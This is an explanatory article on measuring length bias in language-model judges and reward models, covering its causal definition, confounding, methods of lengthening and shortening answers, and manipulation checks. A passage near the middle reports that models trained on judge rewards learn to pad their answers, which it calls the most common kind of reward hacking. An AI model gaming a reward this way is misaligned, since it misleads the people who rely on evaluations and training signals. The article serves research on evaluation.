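# How experiments measure length bias in language model judges

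## What is length bias, and why does it take an experiment to measure it?

A model judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to grade or compare answers written by people or other language models. Its verdict may be a score or the name of the better answer. Length bias is a change in that verdict caused by an answer's length rather than its quality. Some papers call it verbosity bias.

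Language models are used as judges because many questions have no single right answer. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, also do badly on such tasks. People can judge these answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on opening questions, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

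Results like that made the practice common. Developers now use model judges to rank chatbots on public leaderboards, to filter training data and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. Reward models are closely related to these judges. Developers train them on preference data to give any answer a numerical score. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) count reward models among the roles a judge can fill, and much of the research on length covers both judges and reward models.

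### Comparing two answers and scoring one

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to one question and names the better one or declares a tie. A bare-bones prompt (invented here, like the others below) could run:

> Question: Why does bread dough rise?
>
> Answer A: Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gluten traps the gas.
>
> Answer B: Yeast turns sugar in the dough into carbon dioxide and alcohol, and the gluten traps the gas. Warmth speeds the yeast up, which is why bakers leave dough in a warm place.
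>
> Which answer is better? Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

The verdict is a single word, such as "B". Some prompts don't allow a tie, so the judge must pick one answer. Others, as Gu and colleagues note, allow two kinds of tie, one for when both answers are good and one for when both are bad.

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score on a fixed scale:

> Question: Why does bread dough rise?
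>
> Answer: Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gluten traps the gas.
>
> Rate this answer from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

A pointwise verdict might be "7". Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Pointwise judging scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers and that scores may drift when the judge model changes. Comparing two pointwise scores to see which is higher gives a pairwise verdict.

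Prompts used in practice are longer, and their wording can affect how the judge treats length. The default pairwise and pointwise prompts that Zheng and colleagues published both tell the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail", but only the pairwise prompt also tells it to ignore the length of the answers. To follow both instructions, the judge must be able to tell detail from length, and it is not clear that it can.

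### Length bias is a claim about cause

In the bread example, the judge chose answer B, which has 32 words to the other answer's 17 and also tells the reader more. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge chose B for its points about alcohol and warmth, which would be fair, or for its length, which would be biased.

To call the verdict biased is to make a claim about something that did not happen: had the same content arrived at another length, the verdict would have been different. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put claims of this kind into a formula for reward models. They define the effect of any attribute, such as length, as

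ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

ATE stands for "average treatment effect". X is the question, Y(1) is the long version of an answer, and Y(0) is a short version that matches it in every other respect. R is the score, and E means the average over many questions. Length bias is present when the ATE is not zero. The formula needs both versions of each answer, but an ordinary collection of answers contains only one.

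A simple tally estimates something else:

E[ R | long ] − E[ R | short ]

This is the average score of the long answers in the collection minus the average score of the short ones. It combines the effect of length with the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups, and more data will not separate them.

The causal definition also allows for a bias towards either longer or shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues defined the bias as a preference for longer answers, which fitted the judges of 2023 but may not fit every judge since. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that its judge, gpt-6-luna, slightly favours the shorter answer.

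### What a tally of 100 pairs can show

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of ordinary answers, with no ties allowed, and picks the longer answer 70 times. Careful human readers pick the longer answer in 65 of the same pairs. Does the judge have a length bias?

Comparing a judge's 70% rate of choosing the longer answer with 50% would measure its length bias only if longer answers were better exactly half the time, and they seldom are. In an extreme case, *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at three levels of quality, and the longer output came from the higher level in 99.3% of comparisons. A perfect judge and one that only counted words would therefore give almost the same verdicts. *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian-language judging, still measures length bias by how often a judge selects the longer answer, and its highest figure is 56.82%. Without knowing how often the longer answer was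 better, we can't tell whether that is too high, too low or about right.

Comparing 70 with 65 is better, because the human readers' choices give some idea of how often the longer answer was worth choosing. The judge picked longer answers more often than the readers did in this sample, and it disagreed with them on at least five pairs. But the readers also chose longer answers more than half the time, so most of the judge's excess over an even split could be due to the longer answers being better. It would be reasonable to investigate further.

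It does not follow that the judge has a length bias of five points, or any at all.

One reason is that the gap could be due to chance. The judge and the readers may have disagreed on only five pairs, with the judge choosing the longer answer in all five. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven about one time in sixteen. But they may instead have disagreed on 25 pairs, with the judge choosing the longer answer in 15 and the readers in 10. The totals would still be 70 and 65, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten.

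The readers are also an imperfect standard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, at first left length uncontrolled because its designers had found similar biases in humans. If the readers in the example share the bias, then 65 is already too high, the gap understates the judge's bias, and even a gap of zero would not show that the judge is unbiased. If they skimmed and missed real merits in some long answers, the gap overstates the judge's bias.

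Longer answers also tend to have other features, such as lists and headings, that could influence a judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that four of five judges strongly favoured formatted text over plain prose with the same content. When longer answers win more often, the cause could therefore be their formatting rather than their length.

Two different kinds of judge could both prefer the longer answer in 70 of the 100 pairs. One considers only content and finds the longer answer better in 70 pairs, including a few where the human readers missed something. The other strongly favours longer answers and chooses the shorter one only in the 30 pairs where the longer answer contains an obvious blunder. We can't tell from the tally which kind of judge produced it. Real tallies have the same problem. For example, *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests speech models, reports a length preference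 of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for humans.

### Confounding, and the way around it

This problem is called confounding. A comparison is confounded when the supposed cause varies together with something else that also affects the outcome, so the raw difference mixes their effects. Reber and colleagues give an example from film reviews. If the negative reviews in a collection also contain more typing errors, a reward model that responds only to spelling will score them lower and appear to penalize negativity.

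The main confounder in measuring length bias is information. A system with more information about a question gives answers that are both longer and better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), human evaluators preferred GPT-4's answers to a standard set of answers in 10.8% of cases when the prompt asked for concise answers, and in 61.6% when it asked for detailed ones. At least some of that difference probably comes from the added information rather than from bias.

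One response is to adjust for length statistically. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression, a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from which system wrote the answer, how hard the question is and how far the two answers differ in length. They then set the length difference to zero and read off the predicted verdict. This takes little work and can be applied to existing verdicts. But *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a system always writes more than its rival, there are no equal-length comparisons to learn from, and the adjusted figure is guesswork. The method is also less suited to measuring bias than to correcting a ranking, because the regression has a term for length and none for information. When a longer answer wins because it contains more, the adjustment can remove some of that deserved credit too.

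The other response is to run an experiment. Keep the answer, change only its length, and compare the verdicts. A deliberate edit of this kind is a perturbation. Here is Answer A from the bread example again, at 45 words instead of 17:

> Bread dough rises because of yeast. The yeast feeds on the sugar that is in the dough, and as it feeds it gives off a gas, carbon dioxide. The gluten in the dough then traps this gas, so that the gas stays in the dough.

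An experimenter can lengthen an answer without adding facts, then either show the judge both versions side by side or have it score each one separately and subtract one score from the other. If the judge favours the longer version, the reason cannot be extra information, the difficulty of the question or the skill of the original writer, because these are the same for both versions. A single verdict could be due to chance, so the experimenter repeats the procedure over many answers. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, lengthening answers that contained lists by adding reworded copies of those lists.

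Now suppose the judge picks the longer version in 70 of 100 such pairs. This is stronger evidence of length bias than the earlier 70, because a judge indifferent to length would mostly declare ties, or split its choices evenly if it had to choose. One could even argue that the judge should favor the shorter version, since needless words waste the reader's time. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes that view. It lengthens answers by repeating their sentences and treats the result as strictly worse than the original. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also ask people to judge the altered pairs, in case readers do prefer the fuller wording.

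The experiment still assumes that the edit left the answers' quality unchanged, though it no longer requires knowing how good the originals were. This is hard to ensure because added words can clarify an answer or muddle it. Language models, which often do the rewriting, also make unrequested changes; Reber and colleagues found that theirs had corrected typing errors. Still, an experimenter can inspect an edit, while the hidden differences between two unrelated answers are much harder to list or remove.

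### Why the bias matters

A biased judge can put systems in the wrong order. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline system. Dubois and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4 to be concise and then to be verbose, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Some of that rise may reflect useful detail. But when they adjusted the whole leaderboard for length, another version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, and the ranking moved closer to one based on human votes (the correlation increased from 0.94 to 0.98). Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that running more comparisons only narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

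The bias can also spread through training. When developers reward a model according to a judge's verdicts, and longer answers get higher rewards, the model learns to write longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of this behavior.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on a judge's verdicts about whether answers had the desirable features on a checklist, and the answers became much longer. In one medical run, stronger judges working without the checklist rated the trained model about one point higher on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but nearly three points lower on conciseness and one point lower overall. The checklists probably contributed to the extra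 length, since about 90% of their weight went to including things and very little to leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar growth on a set of legal and financial tasks. Answers roughly doubled in length, to about 4,900 tokens (word fragments), regardless of which model graded them. The data do not show whether the extra text was useful detail or padding that the reward encouraged.

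## How are answers made longer or shorter without changing what they say?

Length experiments need a longer or shorter version of each answer. Some experimenters apply a fixed rule, such as repeating the last sentence. Anyone can reproduce this kind of edit exactly, but the result seldom reads like something a person or a chatbot would write. Others ask a language model to rewrite the answer. The rewrite reads naturally, but the model may change more than the length.

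The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose someone asks how to keep cut flowers fresh and receives this answer (invented, like its variants below):

> You can do three simple things to help cut flowers last longer.
>
> 1. Trim the stems at an angle.
> 2. Change the water every two days.
> 3. Keep the vase out of direct sun.

It has 31 words, not counting the list numbers. This is its length after each edit:

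| Edit | Who or what makes it | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 |
| Appending a fixed string | A rule | 50 |
| Repeating the answer's own sentences | A rule | 50 |
| Inserting a rephrased copy of the list | A model writes it, a rule places it | 50 |
| Expansion | A model | 50 |
| Concise and verbose paraphrases | A model | 16 and 50 |
| Trimming filler | A person or a model | 19 |
| Truncation | A rule | 18 |

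The lengthened versions all have 50 words, so any difference between them lies in the wording and not in the amount of text.

### Adding text by rule

The simplest edit is to append the same neutral string to every answer. The string should be pure padding, meaning text that carries no information about the question:

> I hope this answer is useful to you. Please feel free to ask if you have any other questions.

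Adding these 19 words leaves the original answer intact, and the experimenter knows exactly what has changed. But the relative increase depends on the answer's length. The words make the flower answer 61% longer but would make a 310-word answer only 6% longer. An experimenter who wants the same proportion each time needs longer strings for longer answers, and so can't add the same string to every answer.

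A truly neutral string is also hard to find. A judge might reward the polite ending above, or mark it down as irrelevant. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a study of other biases, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) appended short notes to otherwise unchanged answers. With a note that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined", the average score from one judge, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.84 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. With a slightly longer note that the answer was raw AI output that no human had reviewed, the average fell to 5.27. Both notes made the answers longer, so length cannot explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. The notes were far from neutral, but the results suggest that experimenters should try several strings before attributing an effect to length.

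Another rule is to repeat the answer's own sentences, as *BabelJudge* does. Copying the three tips to the end of the flower answer adds 19 words, the same as the string above:

> Trim the stems at an angle. Change the water every two days. Keep the vase out of direct sun.

Restatement lengthens an answer by adding text that repeats or rephrases what the answer already says. It brings in no new topic or tone, and the added length is easy to control, because copying half the sentences makes any answer roughly 50% longer.

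Word-for-word repetition looks like a malfunction, so a sensible judge would mark it down. If the judge still prefers the repetitive version, that is strong evidence of length bias. A preference for the original is harder to interpret, because the judge may have no length bias or a moderate one that its penalty for repetition outweighs.

### The "repetitive list" experiment

Zheng and colleagues tried a less blatant kind of restatement in 2023. They started from MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects ranging from writing to math, and selected 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding any information, and they inserted the rephrased items in front of the original ones. A list of five items became a list of ten. The same edit turns the flower answer into this:

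> You can do three simple things to help cut flowers last longer.
>
> 1. Cut the stem ends on a slant.
> 2. Replace the water every other day.
> 3. Stand the vase away from sunlight.
> 4. Trim the stems at an angle.
> 5. Change the water every two days.
> 6. Keep the vase out of direct sun.

Three judges then compared the new answers with the old ones. Zheng and colleagues counted a failure whenever a judge rated the longer version better. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%). GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

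These percentages are rough because they come from only 23 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 28% for GPT-4 and about 72% to 99% for each of the other two judges. GPT-4 almost certainly resisted this edit better than they did, but the sample is too small to estimate its failure rate precisely.

Zheng and colleagues also showed the judges pairs of identical answers, and all three judges always declared a tie. This shows that the judges don't always pick a winner, but they might still favor whichever answer comes first when the answers differ. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and showed the judges the two similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%.

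The published example of the list experiment puts the longer answer first. The description of the experiment does not mention a position swap (judging each pair a second time with the answers in reverse order). If the longer answer always came first, some of the 91.3% could be due to position.

The published example uses a question about what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves and who named it. The original answer has 116 words, including a list of two processes, and the edit adds 25. GPT-3.5 chose the longer version as "more comprehensive". Claude-v1 also chose it, partly because it mentioned who coined the term, although the shorter version contained the same sentence. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the original.

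The edit also introduced defects. The new items carry odd labels such as "Transcription rephrased", which may have made the repetition easier to spot. The list of processes now has four entries, although there are only two processes. Similarly, the flower answer's opening sentence still mentions three things, but six follow. An unbiased judge would therefore have good reason to prefer the original in such pairs rather than call a tie. This makes the high failure rates of Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 stronger evidence of length bias, and GPT-4's low rate weaker evidence that it has none. GPT-4 may have had a mild preference for length that the defects outweighed.

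Dsouza (2023), in *Comparing verbosity bias in Human and LLM based evaluators*, also objected that strong models do not typically write lists like these, so the test may be of little use for real benchmarks. This limits what the failure rates can predict, but the finding still stands that two widely used judges preferred answers that repeated everything in the list.

### Asking a model for a longer version

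An expansion is a wordier rewrite of an answer that is meant to add no new facts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes the full text of an expansion prompt, which tells GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make a text about 50% longer while preserving its facts, structure and conclusions. The model may add "redundant phrasing", examples that restate existing points and elaborations of claims already made, but no new facts or arguments.

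The study took pairs in which one answer was known to be worse and used this prompt to expand only that answer. This tests whether extra length can make a judge prefer an answer that should lose. A length bias must be stronger to show up in this test than in a comparison between an answer and its own expansion.

The prompt asks for something difficult. It is hard to elaborate on a claim, or to give another example of it, without telling the reader anything new. A model might expand the flower answer like this:

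Cut flowers last longer if you trim the stems at an angle so they take up water more easily, change the water every two days, and keep the vase well out of direct sun.

This version reads far better than the repetitive list, but it adds a reason for trimming the stems, which a judge could fairly credit. It also turns the numbered list into a paragraph. The added reason should help the longer version, and the lost formatting should hurt it with any judge that favors formatted text, so the verdict mixes both effects with the effect of length. An experimenter could add an instruction to keep the list, but such instructions prevent only the changes the experimenter foresees.

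Models can miss the target length as well. In 16 of Soumik's 50 expansion pairs, the version that was supposed to be longer came out shorter. Experimenters therefore have to count the words in each rewrite instead of assuming the model followed the request.

Model-written edits are also harder to reproduce than mechanical ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0.3. Even at this low setting, the same prompt may produce a different expansion each time. Repeating such an experiment exactly requires the rewritten answers as well as the prompt.

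### Rewriting both versions

When a judge compares an original answer with an expanded version, only the expanded version has passed through the rewriting model. Any other change the model makes, such as smoothing the style, therefore affects only that version. Reber and colleagues found that imperfect rewrites can substantially distort the estimated effect. They address this by rewriting twice, so that both versions they compare are rewrites.

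Asking a model for two paraphrases of the same answer, one concise and one verbose, follows a similar logic. Here is a concise paraphrase of the flower answer, with 16 words:

> Cut flowers last longer with angled stems, fresh water every two days and no direct sun.

And a verbose one, with 50:

> Cut flowers will last for a longer time if you give their stems a trim at an angle, if you change the water that they stand in once every two days, and if you keep the vase in a place that the direct rays of the sun do not reach.

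Neither version has a list, so formatting no longer differs between them. The verbose version is about three times as long as the concise one, a much larger difference than the earlier edits produced. But the two still differ in more than length. "Angled stems" is vaguer than an instruction to trim them, and the verbose sentence is clumsy. A judge that preferred the concise version might be reacting to the clumsiness rather than the length.

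Xu and colleagues produced a wordier and a shorter version of each original answer. One original is a 28-word answer to a multiple-choice question about a man lying on moss and looking up at trees. The wordier version has 44 words. It opens with "Looking carefully at the passage" and changes "the answer is (B)" to "the most appropriate answer in this case would be (B)". The facts are the same, but the new version sounds more careful at the start and less certain at the end. The shorter version has 19 words and ends with "Answer: (B)".

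Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose by only 0.16 points when the answers became wordier, but it fell by 0.60 when they became shorter. Shortening the answers therefore had nearly four times the effect of lengthening them, a difference that an experiment testing only one direction would have missed.

The difference could mean that this judge penalizes brevity more than it rewards length, or that the shorter versions lost something of value. Human raters compared a sample of 250 edited answers with the originals and found them about equally good (2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means equivalent). But Xu and colleagues report a single average for lengthened and shortened answers together, so the ratings don't show whether the shortened ones were worse.

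A paraphrase can help separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for model judges, includes longer and shorter rewrites and, as a separate test, paraphrases that change the wording but keep the meaning. If a paraphrase of the same length moves a judge's score as much as a longer or shorter rewrite does, the rewriting is probably responsible rather than the length.

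### Trimming filler

The opposite approach is to start with an ordinary answer and remove the words that do no work. In the flower answer the opening sentence can go, because the question already makes clear what the list is for:

> 1. Trim the stems at an angle.
> 2. Change the water every two days.
> 3. Keep the vase out of direct sun.

That leaves 19 words. They all come from the original, so this edit cannot introduce a new fact. It also avoids Dsouza's objection, because nobody has inflated the longer version. If a judge scores the trimmed version lower, the experimenter can at least identify the exact words that made the difference.

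Removing filler can shorten a rambling answer substantially, but it may cut only a few words from a tight one, which is too little for a useful test. Limiting the experiment to answers that can be shortened enough would leave a sample of unusually wordy ones.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as filler, and removing even a small word can change the meaning. In the moss example, the original text has moss and trees "typically found in a forest". The shortened version drops "typically", which makes the claim slightly stronger. Opening sentences can also be useful. The one in the flower answer gives the number of tips, which some readers would want to know. When a model does the trimming, it may also rephrase what remains, and the edit then has the same weaknesses as any other rewrite.

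### Cutting off the end

Truncation removes the end of an answer, usually at a sentence boundary:

> You can do three simple things to help cut flowers last longer.
>
> 1. Trim the stems at an angle.

This version has 18 words, one fewer than the trimmed version, but it leaves out two of the three tips. A judge that evaluates content should rate the two versions very differently.

Truncation removes content from an answer, so it serves as a check and cannot measure length bias the way the other edits do. In a truncation control, the judge should prefer the longer answer because it is complete. Soumik, for example, cut 25 long answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The control is most informative for a judge that prefers the shorter version in other tests. If that judge still chooses the complete answer here, it probably penalizes padding rather than length itself.

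A judge that only counted words would pass the control every time, because the complete answer is always longer, so passing doesn't prove that a judge is fair. The control can also be too easy. When "three simple things" is followed by a single tip, any reader can tell that something is missing without knowing anything about flowers. Cutting content without leaving such a clue would better test whether the judge values what was lost.

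### Early studies that did not edit answers

Later papers, including Soumik's, cite two other studies from 2023 as evidence of length bias. Both reported that judges favored longer text, but neither varied the length of a fixed answer.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used unedited answers because they did not want to assume that lengthening a text leaves its quality unchanged. They had Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, answer each of three creative writing prompts 100 times. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large.

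Because the longer answers may have been better, Saito and colleagues then turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose between pairs of answers from an assistant. GPT-4 usually agreed with the human choice when people had preferred the longer answer, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measured bias as the gap between these two agreement rates, which was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

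The comparison with human choices is an improvement, but even a perfect judge could show such a gap. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people choose wrongly, at random, in 20% of all pairs. They are then right about 90% of the time when they choose the longer answer, but only about 63% of the time when they choose the shorter one. A judge that was always correct would agree with them at those rates, and would score the difference, 0.27, on this measure. The real error rate in the dataset may be higher or lower, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's 0.328 reflects a bias. The difference between the two judges is easier to interpret, since both were compared with the same human choices.

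Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled length more directly, by specifying it in the prompt. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and, separately, in about 50. Some prompts also asked for factual mistakes or for the English of a language learner. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and corrected those that did not meet the requirements. GPT-4, Claude-1 and human judges then compared the resulting 12 kinds of answer in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a higher rating means more expected wins.

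GPT-4 as judge rated correct answers of about 100 words at 1482 and those of about 50 words at 1096, a gap that implies the longer answer would win about nine times in ten. It even rated 100-word answers with several minor factual errors (1206) above the short correct ones. Human experts, who judged a much smaller sample, rated those two kinds almost equally, at 1024 and 1029.

It is worrying that a judge would rank a longer answer with errors above a shorter one without them, but the two answers to a question differed in content. GPT-4 could give more advice in 100 words than in 50, and the judge was explicitly prompted to consider the level of detail. Some of the 386-point gap between the long and short correct answers is therefore probably justified. To find out how much, Wu and Aji would have needed to shorten the 100-word answers without losing any advice, but GPT-4 wrote the 50-word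 answers from scratch.

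## How can the experimenter be sure that only length changed?

Length is never the only thing that changes. Extra words either tell the reader something or take up the reader's time, and a judge could fairly react to either. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance what verdict the judge should give after each edit, then run a manipulation check to test whether the edit changed the length and whether the quality is what was intended.

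### The verdict an unbiased judge should give

The target verdict depends on what the edit does to the answer's quality:

| Edit | Effect on quality, if the edit works | Target verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Slightly worse | The shorter version |
| Padding | The same or slightly worse | The shorter version or a tie |
| Neutral expansion | None | A tie |
| Trimming filler | The same or slightly better | The shorter version or a tie |
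| Truncation | Worse | The longer version |

If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the expected result is an even split instead of a tie. In pointwise judging, a neutral expansion should leave the score unchanged, and truncation should lower it.

The choice of target can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a judge compares 100 answers with lengthened copies, picks the shorter version 60 times and the longer version 10 times, and declares 30 ties.

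If the added text made the copies neither better nor worse, every verdict should have been a tie. The judge was then wrong in 70 pairs, mostly in favor of the shorter version, which shows a bias against length. If the added text was only repetition, the shorter version should always have won. The judge was then wrong in 40 pairs, and each time it rated the longer version too highly, so the same verdicts show a bias towards length. If the added text was useful, the 10 votes for the longer version may be the only correct ones.

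An experimenter who sets the target after seeing the verdicts can reach almost any conclusion. People can dispute even a target set in advance, because repetition isn't always a flaw. Repeating three tips about cut flowers is a flaw, but a recap at the end of long instructions can help the reader.

### When the longer version says more

The most serious risk in lengthening an answer is adding information. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a 10-word answer saying that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version adds that jogging and cycling are good choices, that 30 minutes a day is a sensible minimum and that exercise lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. It also calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". A judge might choose the longer version for its new facts or reject it for its stilted prose, rather than because of its length.

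Their prompt told GPT-4o to make each answer longer but change nothing else. No writer could follow that instruction literally.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tries to separate information from the other things that make an answer good. It splits quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually increases with length. The study estimates it with a statistical measure called conditional entropy.

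GPT-4 wrote the answers and also judged them. The answers it was prompted to make biased, illogical or rambling had about the same information mass as its ordinary answers, but won far less than half of their comparisons with them. When the prompt asked for detail, information mass and win rate both rose.

Human judges in the same study gave the concise answers 10.8% and the detailed ones 61.6%, while GPT-4 gave them 16.0% and 65.8%. GPT-4 was more lenient on the concise answers than people were, whereas a judge that liked length more than people do should have been harsher. This suggests that people shared much of GPT-4's preference for detailed answers.

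The study also asked GPT-4 for answers within set length ranges. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although the measured information kept rising. The study attributes the drop to lower desirability. That is plausible, but the framework can explain any result this way, because it implies that an answer with more information can lose only if it is less desirable. The detailed and concise answers also differed in both length and information, so comparing them cannot show that length has no effect of its own.

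An experimenter who wants to isolate length should check directly that both versions contain the same information. One way is to break each version into separate claims and compare the two lists. In the exercise example, the extra claims would be obvious.

Unintended changes can be hard to notice. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For comparison, the study also included edits that were meant to be harmless, such as longer versions of the same sentences. The model that wrote the longer versions added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". These look like filler, but each one asserts something that the evidence may not support.

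Three annotators compared the versions without knowing which one was the edit. In 31 of the 46 pairs in the first batch, a majority found that the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. Chen and colleagues revised the prompt three times, but the model kept adding phrases that did this. They then had a program reject any sentence that contained a phrase from a fixed list, which cut the number of changed pairs to 5 of 46.

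The annotators still disagreed about another kind of addition, a short gloss that identifies something more precisely (as in "aspirin, a common painkiller"). One annotator thought the additions changed the claim in 32 of the 46 new pairs, and the other two almost never thought so.

Chen and colleagues had decided beforehand to drop any type of edit on which annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. They dropped padding, where agreement was 69%, and elaboration, where it was 40%. Agreement was at least 97% for changes of format, tone and word order. Whether a claim overreaches depends on small differences in wording, so annotators asked about general quality might have been more forgiving. Still, the result shows that an experimenter cannot assume that added words are neutral.

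### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

A model asked to make an answer longer or shorter can also change its tone, fluency or formatting. A program can easily detect some of these changes by counting headings, list items and hedging words in both versions. It can then discard any pair that differs too much, though it will miss changes the experimenter didn't think to look for.

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed for reward models, does not require a list of possible changes. Let y be a short answer, R the score and Re(y, long) the result of asking a model to lengthen y. The obvious estimate of the effect of length compares the rewrite with the original:

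R( Re(y, long) ) − R( y )

RATE instead asks the model to shorten its own longer version again, and compares the two rewrites:

R( Re(y, long) ) − R( Re(Re(y, long), short) )

If the original answer is long, the steps run the other way:

R( Re(Re(y, short), long) ) − R( Re(y, short) )

The average of these differences over all the answers is the estimated effect of length.

Suppose, for example, that being long adds 0.2 points to a response's score and that any rewrite also polishes the prose, which adds 0.5. For a short original, a single rewrite gives an estimate of 0.7, because the longer version gains from both. For a long original, the estimate is −0.3, because the shortened version loses 0.2 but gains 0.5, so the original scores 0.3 lower. RATE gives 0.2 in both cases, because it compares two rewritten versions that have both gained the 0.5.

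In one published example, GPT-4o changed more than the length of an answer listing the advantages of solid-state drives. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.134 and the longer version 0.174, but GPT-4o had also corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs". When it shortened the text again, it kept the correction and an explanation that these drives are smaller than hard disks, and the score fell only to 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer version would attribute 0.040 points to length, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and attributes 0.010.

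Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel. In one case the misspelled review scored −7.6, and both of GPT-4o's rewrites scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the number of errors increased, and RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

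A second test measured the effect of length itself on a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text is. Its scores should depend little on length. Reber and colleagues assembled collections of reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As that likelihood rose, simply comparing the scores of long and short reviews made length appear to matter more. The single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, while RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

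For several leading reward models, the simple comparison produced much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They did not test language models prompted to give verdicts.

RATE assumes that rewriting has the same side effects whether the model lengthens or shortens an answer, and that their effect on the score adds to that of length. Corrected spelling probably meets the first assumption, but information often does not. If a new fact survives the shortening, like the one about the size of the drives, RATE cancels out its effect. If the model adds a fact when lengthening and removes it when shortening, RATE counts the fact's effect as an effect of length. An experimenter who uses RATE therefore still has to compare the claims in the two versions.

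### When padding looks odd

Mechanical padding avoids the side effects of rewriting, but it can look strange enough to affect the judge's verdict. In one experiment in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, each of GPT-4's answers appeared three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. A penalty for word-for-word repetition could outweigh a moderate length bias and so hide it.

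An experimenter who lengthens an answer with an irrelevant ending can give the short version an irrelevant ending too, so that the main difference between them is length. For example, the short version can end with "Hope this helps!" and the long version with several sentences to the same effect. The experimenter can also ask readers whether either version looks unnatural, and discard the pairs in which one does.

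### Asking people to compare the versions

The most direct manipulation check is to ask people whether the edit changed the quality. Xu and colleagues did this with 250 pairs drawn at random from their length edits, each consisting of an original answer and a longer or shorter version. Three raters from a pool of six computer science graduate students rated each pair on four dimensions, using a scale from 1 (the edited version is much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better).

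| Dimension | Average rating | Ratings of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.01 | 2.4% |
| Logical coherence | 2.98 | 3.6% |
| Completeness | 2.96 | 4.7% |
| Overall quality | 2.94 | 6.3% |

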